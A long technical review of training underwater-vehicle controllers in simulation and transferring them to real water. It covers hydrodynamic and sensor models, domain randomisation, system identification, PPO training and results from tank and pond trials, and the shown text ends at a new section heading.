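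Developers who train policies often simplify Fossen's equation too. They most commonly leave out added mass, because its force depends on the acceleration that the simulator has yet to calculate. Cai and colleagues omit it, as does the fastest of Zhang and colleagues' three models. The BlueROV2 Heavy figures suggest that without added mass, the simulated vehicle would accelerate sideways at twice the correct rate. Some developers also treat each axis separately, so a simulated vehicle drifting sideways never starts to turn as a real one would. Varying the parameters during training can make up for some of these errors.

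### Thrusters

The thrust a propeller produces differs from the thrust the controller commands. Simulators usually model this difference in two stages, first from the command to the propeller's speed and then from that speed to the thrust.

A thruster has a dead zone around zero, in which small commands produce no thrust. For the Blue Robotics T100 thruster, *Modeling and Soft-fault Diagnosis of Underwater Thrusters with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2018) gives a dead zone of 25 microseconds either side of neutral, in a control signal that runs about 400 microseconds each way. The dead zone matters most during station keeping, which consists largely of small corrections in alternating directions. The vehicle drifts until the controller's command is large enough to produce thrust.

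Thrusters also take time to respond. A simple model closes a fixed fraction of the gap between the actual thrust T and the commanded thrust at each step:

Tₖ = Tₖ₋₁ + (Δt/λ) · (T_command − Tₖ₋₁)

Here Δt is the length of the step and λ is the lag. *Sim-to-Real RL for ASVs using SysID* (2026), a study of a surface vessel, uses a lag of 0.15 seconds. A thruster with this lag reaches 63% of a new command after 0.15 seconds and 98% after about 0.6 seconds. The T100 in the 2018 tests was much slower, taking an average of 0.59 seconds to react at all and 2.95 seconds to settle. The tests covered the thruster together with its speed controller, so a team needs to measure its own thruster and controller together before it trusts a standard figure.

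The last element is the thrust curve. Thrust rises roughly with the square of the propeller's speed and is usually weaker in reverse. *Ocean Current-Harnessing Stage-Gated MPC* (2026) fits separate forward and reverse curves for the T200, the thruster on the BlueROV2, to the manufacturer's data at 16 volts. A real battery's voltage falls as it drains, which reduces thrust. Thrust also decreases as the vehicle gains speed, because the propeller meets water that is already flowing towards it. *Sim-to-Real RL for ASVs using SysID* models this by reducing thrust in proportion to the vehicle's speed.

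Stonefish lets users choose among five models of the propeller's response and four of its thrust. MarineGym, built by Chu and colleagues, can also use a neural network trained on measurements of a real thruster. Cai and colleagues' simulator uses a simpler model in which the thrusters respond instantly.

### Cameras, sonar and navigation sensors

Water absorbs light, red light most strongly, and particles scatter some of it back into the camera as haze. Song, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *OceanSim*, model both effects. They start with the image that a camera would record in air and change each of its three colours:

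I = J · e^(−a·d) + B · (1 − e^(−b·d))

J is the object's brightness in air, d is the distance to the object, and B is the brightness of the water at a great distance. The coefficient a sets how fast light from the object fades, and b sets how fast haze builds up. If a is 0.6 per metre for red and 0.05 for blue, 5% of the red light from an object five metres away reaches the camera, and 78% of the blue. Higher values of a and b represent murkier water.

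Song and colleagues compared OceanSim's colours with real images of a colour board in a test tank. The error, measured as an angle where zero is a perfect match, averaged 7.9 degrees in one view and 13.8 in another. A rival method scored 10.0 and 12.6, so OceanSim was more accurate only in the first view. The team had tuned every method by hand to resemble the real images, so the test shows that OceanSim's formula can imitate water that someone has already photographed. Predicting how a camera will perform at a new site is harder.

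In the deep sea, the only light may come from the vehicle's own lamps. *Beyond Shallow-Water Photorealism* (Grimaldi, Di Maria and colleagues, 2026) extends Stonefish to simulate these conditions by passing its images to a separate program that adds moving lamps and their haze. The camera model does not calculate the distortion that occurs in real underwater images because light bends as it passes through the camera's window.

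Simulated sonar works in a similar way. The simulator traces rays from the sonar to the nearest surfaces and uses each surface's material, angle and distance to calculate the strength of the echo. Song and colleagues then add random noise to imitate the speckle in real sonar images. Stonefish also imitates ghost images and echoes that persist from one frame to the next. OceanSim's formula leaves out sound that bounces off several surfaces before it returns, although such echoes are likely among the steel legs of a platform.

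The simplest models of navigation sensors add random noise to the true value. These errors largely cancel out over time, but a real sensor's errors can drift in one direction for hours, so a navigation system tested with the simple models will look more accurate in simulation than it is at sea. Grimaldi, Di Maria and colleagues gave the Stonefish simulator a slowly wandering error for its DVL, the sensor that measures speed over the seabed. Over three simulated hours with the vehicle at rest, the error in its estimated position grew by 0.56 metres an hour, compared with 0.21 under the old model. They checked their new IMU model against more than nine hours of recordings from a real IMU, but compared the new DVL model only with the old one.

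### What is usually missing

Most simulators leave out the cable. An AUV has none, but tank tests often use a tethered BlueROV2. With a drag coefficient of 1, ten metres of cable 8 mm thick lying across a current of 0.3 m/s has a drag of 3.6 N, more than half that of the hull in the earlier example. Stonefish can simulate a cable as a chain of small spheres connected by joints.

Turbulence is harder to include. Aldhaheri and colleagues describe a common approach that varies the current randomly, with each value depending partly on the last. This makes the current unsteady but does not reproduce individual eddies or their effect on drag. *The effects of free stream turbulence on the hydrodynamic characteristics* (2018) found that the drag coefficient of an AUV hull fell as the incoming water became more turbulent. Structures cause related errors. Water behind a pile in a current is slower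 and swirls, so a vehicle inspecting the downstream side will not meet the steady current of a typical simulation.

Simulators also leave out the algae and barnacles that roughen the hull and add weight on long deployments. A developer can imitate this growth by raising the drag and mass, but has to guess by how much.

Parts do not fail in a simulation unless someone programs them to. *Cross-platform Learning-based Fault Tolerant Surfacing Controller for Underwater Robots* (2025) adds specific actuator failures to a simulation of three robots of different design, based on Fossen's equation. Sensor dropouts also have to be programmed in. A real DVL stops giving valid speeds when too many of its beams are out of range of the seabed. OceanSim includes these dropouts and the way the DVL's update rate changes with distance. A policy trained without dropouts may behave unpredictably the first time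 a speed reading is missing.

A team can learn a general correction instead of modelling each missing effect. Torroba and colleagues tracked a real vehicle with cameras in a tank, compared its motion with that of a simulated copy, and trained a model to predict the difference. The correction can include any effect present in the tank, even one that nobody has identified, but not swell, marine growth or a strong current if the tank had none.

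### Comparing the main platforms

The older packages, UUV Simulator and its successor DAVE, run on Gazebo, a general robot simulator that does not calculate water forces itself. They add a version of Fossen's equation and a range of underwater sensors, but their images are less realistic than those of newer platforms, which have specialised.

| Platform | Water forces | Sensors | Speed | Main gap |
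|---|---|---|---|---|
| UUV Simulator and DAVE | Fossen's equation with fitted coefficients | Camera, sonar, DVL and others | DAVE: about 1,000 steps per second at best | Basic images |
| Stonefish | Surface mesh | The widest range, including acoustic positioning and modems | Hundreds of steps per second or fewer | Too slow for very large training runs |
| HoloOcean 2.0 | Fossen's equation, for torpedo-shaped vehicles only | Detailed sonar and realistic images | Hundreds of steps per second or fewer | No Fossen model for hovering vehicles |
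| MarineGym | Fossen's equation with fitted coefficients | Mainly the vehicle's own position and motion | About 250,000 steps per second | Incomplete model of light and turbidity |
| OceanSim | No accurate model | Camera, sonar and DVL | About 30 sonar images per second | Unsuitable for training low-level control |

The speeds of the first four platforms come from Chu and colleagues, who add up the steps of all simulated copies. They warn that test conditions differed, so only the order of magnitude is meaningful. MarineGym reaches its speed by running more than 8,000 copies at once on one consumer graphics card, with each copy advancing only about 30 steps per second.

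*A Preview of HoloOcean 2.0* (Romrell, Austin and colleagues, 2025) lists several limits that matter for control. The user sets the current for each vehicle separately, so two vehicles side by side can be in different currents. The sea surface is flat and its waves are only visual, so the simulator is a poor guide to launch, recovery or shallow work in swell. The release included a BlueROV2, but Fossen's model for hovering vehicles was still in development. According to *Testing and Evaluation of Underwater Vehicle Using Hardware-In-The-Loop Simulation with HoloOcean* (2025), the next version, 2.0.1, still came with only the torpedo model, although users can add their own.

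OceanSim produced 28 to 32 sonar images per second in three test scenes, while HoloOcean 1.0 produced 1.5 to 3.8 on the same computer and needed five to eight minutes to prepare each new scene. HoloOcean's developers have since tested a faster method on a simple echo sounder, cutting the time per step from 0.055 to 0.012 seconds.

Testing also requires repeatable results. Grimaldi, Cieślak and colleagues criticise PhysX, the physics engine in HoloOcean, for giving slightly different results each time the same test runs. An engineer who sees a collision in one run may be unable to reproduce it in the next. The researchers develop a competing simulator, but a team can easily check their claim by running a test twice.

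Chu and colleagues suggest training a policy in MarineGym, then testing it in a slower, more detailed simulator before it goes into the water. The second test can reveal that a policy relies on an error in MarineGym, as long as the other simulator doesn't share that error. Stonefish and MarineGym calculate drag differently, so a drag error in one may not appear in the other. But if neither simulates the eddies behind a pile, a policy can pass in both and still hit the pile.

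## How is a controller trained in simulation so that it works in water?

A basic training run produces a controller for the simulated vehicle. To get one that also works on the real vehicle, engineers vary the simulator, calibrate it, or make the controller less sensitive to the simulator's errors. Cai and colleagues did only a little of this, so their run is the easiest to follow.

### One training run from start to finish

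To build the simulated vehicle, Cai and colleagues measured the size and mass of CUREE, their six-thruster AUV, and estimated its inertia. The simulator then calculated drag for a box with the same mass and inertia. The simulated vehicle weighs 22.7 kg and displaces almost exactly its own weight of water.

The policy's 17 inputs are three numbers for the offset from the setpoint, four each for the desired and current orientation, and three each for linear and rotational velocity. The offset is measured along the vehicle's own axes, so a setpoint one metre ahead gives the same input anywhere in the ocean, and the policy does not need to be trained at each location. The software converts each of the policy's outputs into a motor signal using the manufacturer's data.

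The reward at each step adds similar terms for orientation and thrust to the one for position:

r = λ₁ · exp(−d²) + λ₂ · exp(−θ) + λ₃ · exp(−|a|²)

Here d is the distance from the setpoint in metres, θ is the orientation error in radians, a is the list of six commands, and the λs are weights. The second part of the reward is 0.84 for an orientation error of 10 degrees and 0.35 for one of 60 degrees. The third part is 0.94 when all six thrusters run at a tenth of full power and 0.22 when they run at half power. The weights determine how much accuracy the policy gives up to save thrust. The formula has no penalty for sudden changes of command.

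All 2,048 simulated vehicles use the same policy, with some randomness in the commands so that they try different things. If each makes one three-second attempt, together they gather 1.7 hours of experience.

The algorithm that learns from this experience is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which most of the recent underwater work also uses. PPO trains a second network, the critic, to estimate how much reward a vehicle can expect from its current state. The advantage A of a command is the reward that followed it minus the critic's estimate, so a positive A means that the command turned out better than expected. PPO then adjusts the policy to maximise the average of

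min( ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

where ρ is the probability of the command under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one, and clip keeps ρ within the stated limits. With ε at 0.2, a common choice, making a good command 50% more likely earns no more than making it 20% more likely. This keeps each update small, which matters because the experience came from the old policy and is a poor guide to how a very different one would behave. The algorithm then discards the data, runs the vehicles again with the new policy, and repeats.

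For the tank test, the team copied the finished policy to CUREE's onboard computer, which ran it about 20 times a second. They limited the offset to the range used in training, so that a distant setpoint would not give the policy an input outside that range.

### What the tank test found

CUREE had to thrust downwards constantly because the team had ballasted it to float, which made it harder to recover from each push with the stick. It also recovered from an unplanned disturbance that an error caused about 1.4 minutes into the run. Cai and colleagues describe the policy as more aggressive than the PID controller they compared it with, which they had tuned with a simple manual method.

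The test included only a few pushes, with no steady current or obstacle, and the team gives no success rate. They calculated the errors from the same position estimate that the controller used, so a mistake in that estimate would not appear in the results. They tested only one policy in water, which they had trained on varied simulated vehicles, so the test cannot show whether the variation helped.

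The policy's lack of memory plausibly explains the vehicle's small lasting errors in pitch and sideways position. Without memory, the policy cannot accumulate error over time as the integral term of a PID controller does. If the real vehicle's balance differs from the training average, the policy applies the extra thrust needed to compensate only while there is an error to correct.

In *Sim2Swim* (Fosso, Amundsen and colleagues, 2025), the policy controls speed and orientation, and a separate program steers the vehicle along its path. The policy's inputs include running totals of the errors in speed and orientation. With this policy, a BlueROV2 Heavy followed a straight line in a pool without lasting errors in speed or heading.

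### Domain randomisation

Domain randomisation trains a policy on many slightly different simulated vehicles. If the range of variation is wide enough, the real vehicle falls within it. Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017) demonstrated the method on land in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*. They varied the simulated physics while training a robot arm to push an object to a target, and the policy performed about as well on the real arm as in simulation.

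The objective, in the form given in *Domain Randomization for Robust, Affordable and Effective Closed-loop Control of Soft Robots* (2023), is to find the policy π that maximises

E over ξ ~ p(ξ) [ E ( Σ γᵗ · r(sₜ, aₜ) ) ]

The symbol ξ stands for one set of simulator parameters, such as volume and drag, and p(ξ) is the distribution from which training draws them. The inner part is the total reward the policy can expect with those parameters. It adds up the reward r for taking command a in state s at each step t, and γ, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count a little less. The outer part averages over all the parameter sets. In practice, the procedure is:

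1. List the parameters that are uncertain or will change between missions.
2. Choose a range for each, such as a volume within 1% of the measured value.
3. At the start of each episode, draw random values for every simulated vehicle.
4. Run all the vehicles with the same policy, usually without giving it the values drawn.
5. Update the policy on the combined experience and repeat.

Averaging can make a controller more cautious. Suppose a policy tuned to a light vehicle earns 1.0 on that vehicle and 0.2 on a heavy one, while a cautious policy earns 0.7 on both. Training on an equal mix favours the cautious policy, even if the real vehicle is light. Averaging can also favour a less safe policy. A policy that earns 1.0 on 95% of the simulated vehicles and nothing on the rest averages 0.95, so it beats a policy that earns 0.9 on all of them. If earning nothing means a collision, training favours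 the more dangerous policy.

In simulation, Cai and colleagues trained three policies with no, small and large variation in the vehicle's properties, then tested each on a vehicle with 1.5 litres less volume and a centre of buoyancy 20 cm ahead of its centre of mass. Without variation, the error in orientation was twice as large as with small variation, and the error in position was a third larger. Large variation was no better than small for orientation, and almost as bad as none for position. On the unchanged vehicle, all three policies did about equally well. The altered vehicle was at the edge of the small range, so the test does not show how the policies handle larger changes.

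Teams choose the ranges largely by judgement, and their choices differ widely. *AquaOrbit* (Yao, Leng and colleagues, 2026) trained a 16 kg robot to circle a printed marker while keeping its camera on the marker, and varied drag and added mass by up to half. Two studies of surface vessels had measured the vessels' hydrodynamics and varied them much less. *Sim-to-Real Transfer and Robustness Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Control with Integrated Perception* (2026), about a vessel that collects floating waste, kept them fixed to avoid making the training problem too large.

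| Study | Source of the drag model | What varied in training |
|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues | A box based on the vehicle's size and weight | Volume by up to 1.5 litres (7%), centre of buoyancy by up to 25 cm |
| Roche and colleagues, at sea | Neural networks trained on flow calculations | Volume by up to 1%, centre of buoyancy by up to 1 cm |
| Yao and colleagues | A published model of the BlueROV2, a different vehicle | Drag and added mass from half to one and a half times the model's values, centre of buoyancy by up to 5 mm per axis |
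| *Sim-to-Real RL for ASVs using SysID* | Measurements of the vessel | Hydrodynamic values by up to 10% |
| *Sim-to-Real Transfer and Robustness Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Control with Integrated Perception* | Measurements of the vessel | Centre of mass by up to 5 cm, thruster strength by up to 10% |

Roche and colleagues derived their ranges from the payload. They calculated how far weights on the stern would shift the vehicle's balance, and concluded that varying the balance by 2 cm and the volume by 2% would cover an extra 0.9 kg. By that measure, the 25 cm that Cai and colleagues used is far more than a new sensor housing requires. A shift that large produces a turning moment of more than 50 newton metres, and training for it may have contributed to the caution Cai and colleagues noticed in their policy.

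Randomisation has mixed effects in water. Zhang and colleagues compared policies trained with and without it in their calibrated simulator. Both held seven of eight setpoints in a pool, but the randomised policy typically took 37 seconds to settle, while the other took 20. When the vehicle followed a moving target, randomisation cut the horizontal error by 37% to 69% on four paths. They found that the effect depended on the water model, the task and the random seed (the number that starts a run's random choices). Varying a water model's parameters also cannot add a force that its equations leave out.

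### System identification

System identification narrows the uncertainty by measuring the vehicle. One way is a coast-down test, like the runs in which Roche and colleagues cut their AUV's thrusters and recorded how it slowed. They simulated the slowdown and adjusted the drag coefficient d until the simulated speeds matched the recorded ones. Their equation for each direction was

m · dv/dt = −d · v

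where m is the effective mass, including added mass, and v is the speed. For vertical motion, they also removed the drift caused by buoyancy.

Suppose a vehicle with an effective mass of 40 kg slows from 0.4 to 0.2 m/s in two seconds. If drag is proportional to speed, the drag coefficient is 40 × ln 2 ÷ 2, or about 14 N per m/s. If drag is proportional to the square of speed, the same readings give a coefficient of 50 N per (m/s)². At 1 m/s, the first model predicts 14 N of drag and the second predicts 50 N. Later speed readings can distinguish the models, since after another two seconds the first predicts 0.10 m/s and the second 0.13 m/s. Sensor noise or a slight current can easily hide a difference of 3 cm/s, so a team needs many runs and should start some of them at high speed.

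Coasting also cannot separate drag from mass. A vehicle with twice the mass and twice the drag slows down in exactly the same way. To separate them, the team has to apply a known force, which is what a step test does. Zhang and colleagues fitted their step tests to

τ = m · dv/dt + d₁ · v + d₂ · |v| · v + b

where τ is the applied force and b is any constant force, such as leftover buoyancy. Imagine that a push of 20 N brings the vehicle to a steady 0.5 m/s and a push of 8.4 N to 0.3 m/s. If b is zero, only d₁ = 10 and d₂ = 60 fit both results. The initial acceleration then gives the mass: 0.5 m/s² under 20 N means 40 kg.

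For vertical motion, the team drove the vehicle down and let it float back up. For roll and pitch, they added the righting moment to the equation. The force also has to be correct, so they measured each thruster's thrust curve, with separate values for forward and reverse.

They checked the fitted model by replaying the recorded pool commands in the simulator and comparing the simulated motion with the real motion. The error was 0.32 on a normalised scale, against 1.10 for a surface-mesh model and 1.37 for a simplified one. The manoeuvres moved the vehicle along or around one axis at a time, so the check covered little of what happens when a vehicle turns while drifting sideways. Roche and colleagues also left out such combined motion because it is hard to repeat with a real vehicle.

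Identified values soon go out of date. In their instrumented tank in Stockholm, Torroba and colleagues used published coefficients to predict two seconds of a BlueROV2 Heavy's motion. The prediction was worse than that of a model without drag, whose few constants they had fitted to data from their own vehicle. A more flexible model fitted to the same data had a third of the published model's error. It expands the 12 numbers that describe the vehicle's motion into more than 500, then uses a simple linear rule to predict the next step. Fitting it took about 15 minutes of recorded driving and under five seconds of computing, so a team could refit it whenever the payload changes.

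### Residual models

The correction that Torroba and colleagues learned in their tank is a residual model, which keeps the simulator and predicts only its errors. They built it for SAM, a slender AUV with two propellers at the stern, as follows:

1. Drive the real vehicle around the tank while motion-capture cameras record its position, and calculate its velocity from the recordings.
2. Put the simulated vehicle in the same state, give it the same commands and advance it by one step of 0.02 seconds.
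3. Subtract the simulated velocity from the measured one. The difference is the residual.
4. Train a neural network to predict the residual from the previous velocity, the simulated velocity and the commands.
5. When the simulator runs on its own, add the predicted residual to its velocity at every step.

The data came from eight recordings totalling about 24 minutes, and the team set aside two segments for testing. Correcting the simulator reduced its average position error after ten simulated seconds from 0.72 to 0.32 metres and its linear velocity error by almost half, but hardly changed its rotational velocity error. In sharp turns with rapid changes of speed, the corrected simulator sometimes became unstable and the simulated vehicle accelerated out of control.

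A likely reason is that the network trained on measured velocities but later had to work with velocities it had corrected itself. A small error at one step makes the next input slightly unfamiliar, and the errors can grow. Torroba and colleagues suggest separate networks for linear and rotational motion, or more varied data.

The researchers tested the simulator's accuracy but did not train a policy in it. Training would make the instability more serious, because reinforcement learning tends to find and exploit simulator errors that give the vehicle extra speed. Engineers would need to limit the size of the correction or keep the simulated vehicle within the speeds and turns that the recordings covered.

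### Noise, delay and lost readings

A policy trained on perfect measurements can react badly to real ones, so developers add errors to its inputs during training. Yao and colleagues matched these errors to their robot's sensors. The error in the measured distance to the marker is typically 7 mm at one metre and 31 mm at three metres. They delayed the camera's measurements by three to five time steps, or roughly 30 to 50 milliseconds, because the real camera software takes about 35 milliseconds. The IMU readings had noise but no delay, as on the real robot.

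They also hid the marker at random for up to 280 steps at a time. When the marker disappears, the software stores the vehicle's depth and roll, along with the heading and pitch that point the camera at the marker's last position. During training, the reward switches from following the orbit to holding these values.

The team removed these features one at a time and tested the policies in Gazebo, a different simulator from the one used for training. The full policy completed all 20 trials with a moving marker. Without the recovery feature, it completed nine. Without training on delay, it completed 18, but two failures in 20 could easily be chance.

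### Penalties on jerky commands

To discourage rapid reversals of thrust, Tunçay and colleagues subtract from the reward a penalty that grows with the difference between the current command and the average of recent ones. A steady command incurs no penalty, however strong it is, but alternating between +1 and −1 incurs a large one because the average is zero.

Yao and colleagues reward the policy for keeping changes between consecutive commands small. They also penalise changes in the rate of rotation over 0.15 seconds, which suppresses wobbles but allows a steady turn. When they removed their measures against jerkiness, rotational acceleration in simulation nearly doubled and the policy completed 16 of 20 trials. However, a policy trained to avoid sudden commands may brake later when it is about to hit a structure.

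### A critic with access to the truth

The critic works only during training, so it can use information that the real vehicle will never have. The robot that Yao and colleagues built has no DVL and cannot measure its linear velocity reliably, so its policy has to work from the marker's position, the orientation and other onboard readings. The critic also receives the true velocity and the true position of the marker, even when the marker is hidden. This makes its estimates of expected reward more accurate, which gives the policy clearer feedback about which commands helped.

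*Privileged Critic Training Enables Sensor-Free Thruster Fault Adaptation in End-to-End RL* (2026) studied thruster faults on a free-floating platform. The policy could cope with faults without a sensor to detect them, and the paper credits the well-informed critic for this more than any memory in the policy. Even so, a better critic cannot give the policy information that the vehicle's sensors do not provide, so a policy without a velocity sensor still has to infer the velocity.

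### Harder tasks in stages

A policy that starts with the hardest version of a task may fail so often that it learns little, so many teams raise the difficulty gradually. Yao and colleagues trained their policy for 4,000 rounds. In the first 1,000, the robot started in a favourable position and later at random points around the marker. In the next 1,000, the marker began to move. After that, the simulator also hid the marker at times, and these interruptions became longer and more frequent over 500 rounds. *Sim-to-Real RL for ASVs using SysID* keeps the wind at zero for the first 8,000 training steps, then raises it over the next 8,000 to as much as 5 or 7 m/s, depending on the task. Chu and colleagues let developers widen the randomisation ranges as the policy improves.

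### What should the policy command?

Cai and colleagues trained a policy that commands each thruster directly. The policy has to learn how the thrusters combine to push or turn the vehicle, and it works only with that arrangement of thrusters. It also depends on an accurate simulation of the thrusters.

The policies that Tunçay and colleagues and Fosso and colleagues trained instead command three forces and three turning moments, and a conventional program called the allocator works out the thrust for each thruster. The allocator used by Zhang and colleagues finds the thrusts that come closest to the requested forces while using little power and staying within each thruster's limits. The policy can learn faster because it doesn't need to learn allocation, which engineers have already solved. But allocation errors reappear when the policy runs on the real vehicle. Fosso and colleagues blame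 imperfect allocation for small tilts when the desired speed changed abruptly. They also suspect that unusual orientations left the vehicle with too little vertical thrust.

A policy can also adjust the gains of a conventional controller, as Chaffre and colleagues did with PID. This restricts the policy most. If its outputs stay within limits that keep the control loop stable, a bad choice can make the vehicle sluggish or cause overshoot, but the policy cannot command full thrust towards a pile when the vehicle is on target. The vehicle still has the weaknesses of PID control, including its dependence on a good position estimate.

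### How fast is training, and does speed make it safer?

Training times have fallen from days to minutes. Fosso and colleagues cite a 2022 rudder controller that took 60 hours to train and a 2025 controller for all six degrees of freedom that took 15 minutes.

| Study | Task | Simulated copies | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues | Circle a marker | 4,096 | About an hour |
| Cai and colleagues | Hold a position and orientation | 2,048 | 10 to 20 minutes |
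| Roche and colleagues | Reach waypoints | 10,000 | 15 minutes or less |
| Fosso and colleagues | Follow a set speed and orientation | 2,048 | Under 3 minutes |
| Tunçay and colleagues | Hold a position and orientation | Up to 4,096 | Under 2 minutes at best |

The times are only roughly comparable because the tasks and computers differ. Fosso and colleagues used a laptop, and their policy stopped improving after about 80 seconds. The two-minute time for Tunçay and colleagues is their best. Of their three algorithms, PPO took under three minutes in almost all settings. Another, which uses the simulator's own equations to work out how to improve the policy, took three to six minutes, and the slowest took eight even with 4,096 copies. The time for Roche and colleagues excludes the days of flow calculations done beforehand.

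Tunçay and colleagues simulate thousands of vehicles in parallel with a simple water model. They also compile the physics and the learning into a single program, which removes much of the overhead.

Fast retraining can improve safety because engineers can adapt the policy to each new payload instead of sending the vehicle out with an unsuitable policy. At three minutes a run, they can also repeat the training 20 times in an hour with different random seeds and see how much the results vary. Zhang and colleagues report policies trained with a single seed, so their results are weak evidence of how another run with the same training setup would turn out.

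A retrained controller needs as much testing as the original, because retraining produces a new network and the old network's test results do not carry over to it. An engineer who raises one PID gain by 10% can usually predict the effect, but retraining changes thousands of values at once, and nobody can tell from them how the vehicle will behave in an untested situation. If a crew bolts on a camera housing two hours before launch, they have time to retrain the policy but perhaps not to test it in the water. The old policy may then be the safer choice, because its tendency to overshoot is at least known.

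Faster training also does not correct errors in the simulator. Tunçay and colleagues' simulator assumes that the centres of mass and buoyancy are perfectly aligned, and it imitates changes in buoyancy by changing gravity. When the real vehicle had to hold a large pitch angle, it settled slightly off target, probably because its centres were not aligned.

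## How have simulation-trained controllers performed in real water?

Most trials of simulation-trained policies take place in tanks and pools, and only a few in a harbour or the open sea. Tanks allow precise measurement but lack most of the conditions an AUV encounters in operation. In any trial, a policy can look better than it is if the vehicle has a very accurate position estimate and the team compares the policy with a weak controller.

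### Holding position in a tank

Chaffre and colleagues compared a learned controller directly with a conventional one in water. They trained the policy for about 2.5 million steps in a simulator, then transferred it to a BlueROV2 Heavy in an indoor tank. They located the vehicle to within about 5 mm by combining its onboard sensors with a camera at the side of the tank, which pointed down at a marker on the vehicle. A cable connected the vehicle to computers beside the tank.

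The policy sets the gains of a PID controller by choosing three positive numbers, τ₁, τ₂ and τ₃, for each direction of movement:

Kp = (τ₁ + τ₂ + τ₃) / (τ₁τ₂τ₃)

Ki = 1 / (τ₁τ₂τ₃)

Kd = (τ₁τ₂ + τ₁τ₃ + τ₂τ₃) / (τ₁τ₂τ₃)

If all three numbers are 1, the gains are Kp = 3, Ki = 1 and Kd = 3. If the policy halves the numbers, the gains become Kp = 12, Ki = 8 and Kd = 6, so the integral gain grows fastest and the damping gain slowest. Any positive numbers give a stable control loop for an idealised vehicle without drag or thruster delay. A real vehicle has both, so the formulas make instability less likely but don't rule it out.

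In the test, the vehicle visited nine setpoints, all at a depth of two metres and within half a metre of the centre of the test area, and held each for about 45 seconds. Chaffre and colleagues ran each controller ten times in still water and ten times with two fixed thrusters creating a current in the tank, about 280 minutes in all.

In still water, the policy's average error was 0.054, 2.35 times smaller than the 0.127 with fixed gains. With the current, its error was 0.098, 3.72 times smaller than the 0.364 with fixed gains. The error combines position in metres with heading in radians, so these figures are not exact distances.

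The policy used slightly more thrust. Chaffre and colleagues reported 15% more control effort in still water and 9% more in the current, but their figures for the individual setpoints average about 9% and 12%. They calculated effort from the commands rather than from the power the thrusters drew.

The fixed-gain controller failed to stabilise the vehicle in the current. Its error was between 0.34 and 0.38 at every setpoint, which looks like a steady offset. An integral term should remove such an offset, so the integral gain was probably too low to do so in 45 seconds. The gains that Chaffre and colleagues call optimal were calculated from a model of the vehicle, not tuned in the tank. An afternoon of tuning in the same current might have closed much of the gap with the policy. The policy's more convincing advantage is that it handled both conditions without retuning.

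It is also hard to say which real current the test resembles, because Chaffre and colleagues give the thrust of the two thrusters that made the test current, about 8 N each, but not the speed of the water at the vehicle.

An earlier trial was less successful. According to Chaffre and colleagues, Knudsen, Nielsen and Schjølberg used a policy in 2019 to control the horizontal position of a BlueROV2, while a conventional controller handled depth and orientation. The vehicle could hold its position in a tank, but it was less accurate than in simulation, especially when it had to visit the four corners of a rectangle.

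### Entering a dock

Docking is harder than hovering because the vehicle has to touch a structure without hitting it too hard. In *Sim-to-reality adaptation for Deep Reinforcement Learning applied to an underwater docking application*, Chaarani, Palomeras and Ridao (2026) trained a policy to lower the Girona AUV into a docking station. Funnels on the station guide the vehicle in if it arrives no more than 25 cm off centre. A downward-facing camera locates the station from a marker on it.

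The policy was trained in Stonefish, which simulates collisions as well as water forces, with 20 copies of the simulation running at once for about three hours on an ordinary gaming computer. It outputs forces and turning moments five times a second. During training, the software added errors to the dock's measured position, and these grew with distance. At three metres, the typical error was 25 cm in each direction, with another error of typically 50 cm added when the dock was out of the camera's view. The reward included a penalty for sudden changes in acceleration, which indicate an impact. After an impact, the software temporarily raised the threshold for the penalty so that one bump did not count several times.

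The policy docked in more than 90% of simulated attempts and in eight of ten attempts in a tank measuring 19 by 9 by 5 metres. Ten attempts are too few to tell whether the real success rate is lower than the simulated one. Chaarani and colleagues do not explain the two failures. The six dockings whose paths they plotted took 30 to 50 seconds each.

For safety, the researchers limited the forces in the tank to 25% or 50% of the vehicle's maximum. This makes any impact gentler, but it also changes how the vehicle responds to the policy. Ignoring drag, a vehicle with a quarter of the force needs four times the distance to stop from a given speed. The policy coped with this at low speed in a tank without a current. The ten attempts did not test how the vehicle would behave at the higher speeds possible if an operator later raised the limit.

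Without being programmed to, the vehicle also pitched its body to brake and swung its nose from side to side as it slid into the funnels. The swinging appeared in both simulation and the tank. Chaarani and colleagues think both skills would be hard to achieve with a conventional controller, but they did not run one in the tank, so nobody knows whether it would have done worse. They also tried another learning algorithm, soft actor-critic (SAC), but reported the PPO policy because it was more stable in the physical tests.

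Other teams have docked real vehicles. *From Simulation to Reality* (2025) describes a policy that also used printed markers to locate the dock and worked in real experiments. Chaarani and colleagues list a third tank trial, in which Yu and Lin's network recognised a ring of lights, and a lake trial by Chu and others. They still say that few controllers have transferred successfully to real underwater vehicles.

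### Keeping a target in view

Yao and colleagues' marker-circling robot had less outside help. It relied on its own camera and ran all its software on board, and its cable carried only start and stop commands. They tested it in a pond measuring five by three metres and 1.8 metres deep.

The robot followed three kinds of orbit. Two of them, a figure-eight and a circle that rose and fell, had not appeared in training. It completed 29 of 35 runs.

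- On a vertical ellipse, it completed seven of eight.
- On the figure-eight, it completed nine of eleven.
- On the rising and falling circle, it completed five of six when people blocked its view of the marker, and eight of ten when they moved the marker with a rod.

The longest interruption lasted about eight seconds. While a board hid the marker, the robot's heading hardly changed, and its pitch and roll stayed within two degrees. When the robot lost the marker by turning too far, it found the marker again within 2.5 seconds.

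In the pond, the robot was an average of 13 to 16 cm from its intended path, close to the 13 to 14 cm in the second simulator. Its camera's aim was off by an average of 7 to 12 degrees, compared with about 5 in the simulator. The robot calculated the path it had taken from its camera and IMU, without an independent measurement, so these figures would not show an error in that calculation.

Yao and colleagues compared the policy with a PID controller only in the second simulator. With a moving marker, the PID controller completed five of 20 trials. After they added a hand-written rule that made the vehicle hold its orientation and depth whenever the marker disappeared, it completed 18. The policy's own recovery feature raised its completions from nine to 20. Handling the loss of the marker therefore improved completion much more than replacing the PID controller with a learned one. The policy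 aimed the camera more accurately, with an average error of 5.2 degrees against 9.6 for the PID controller with the rule, but the two stayed equally close to the intended path.

The pond's size also contributed to the failures. On the ellipse and the figure-eight, the robot failed at the lowest point of the path, where it touched the floor, pitched abruptly and lost the marker. In the runs with a moving marker, the robot failed once because the marker approached too quickly and once because the marker fell off its mount.

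### Learning from a pilot's commands

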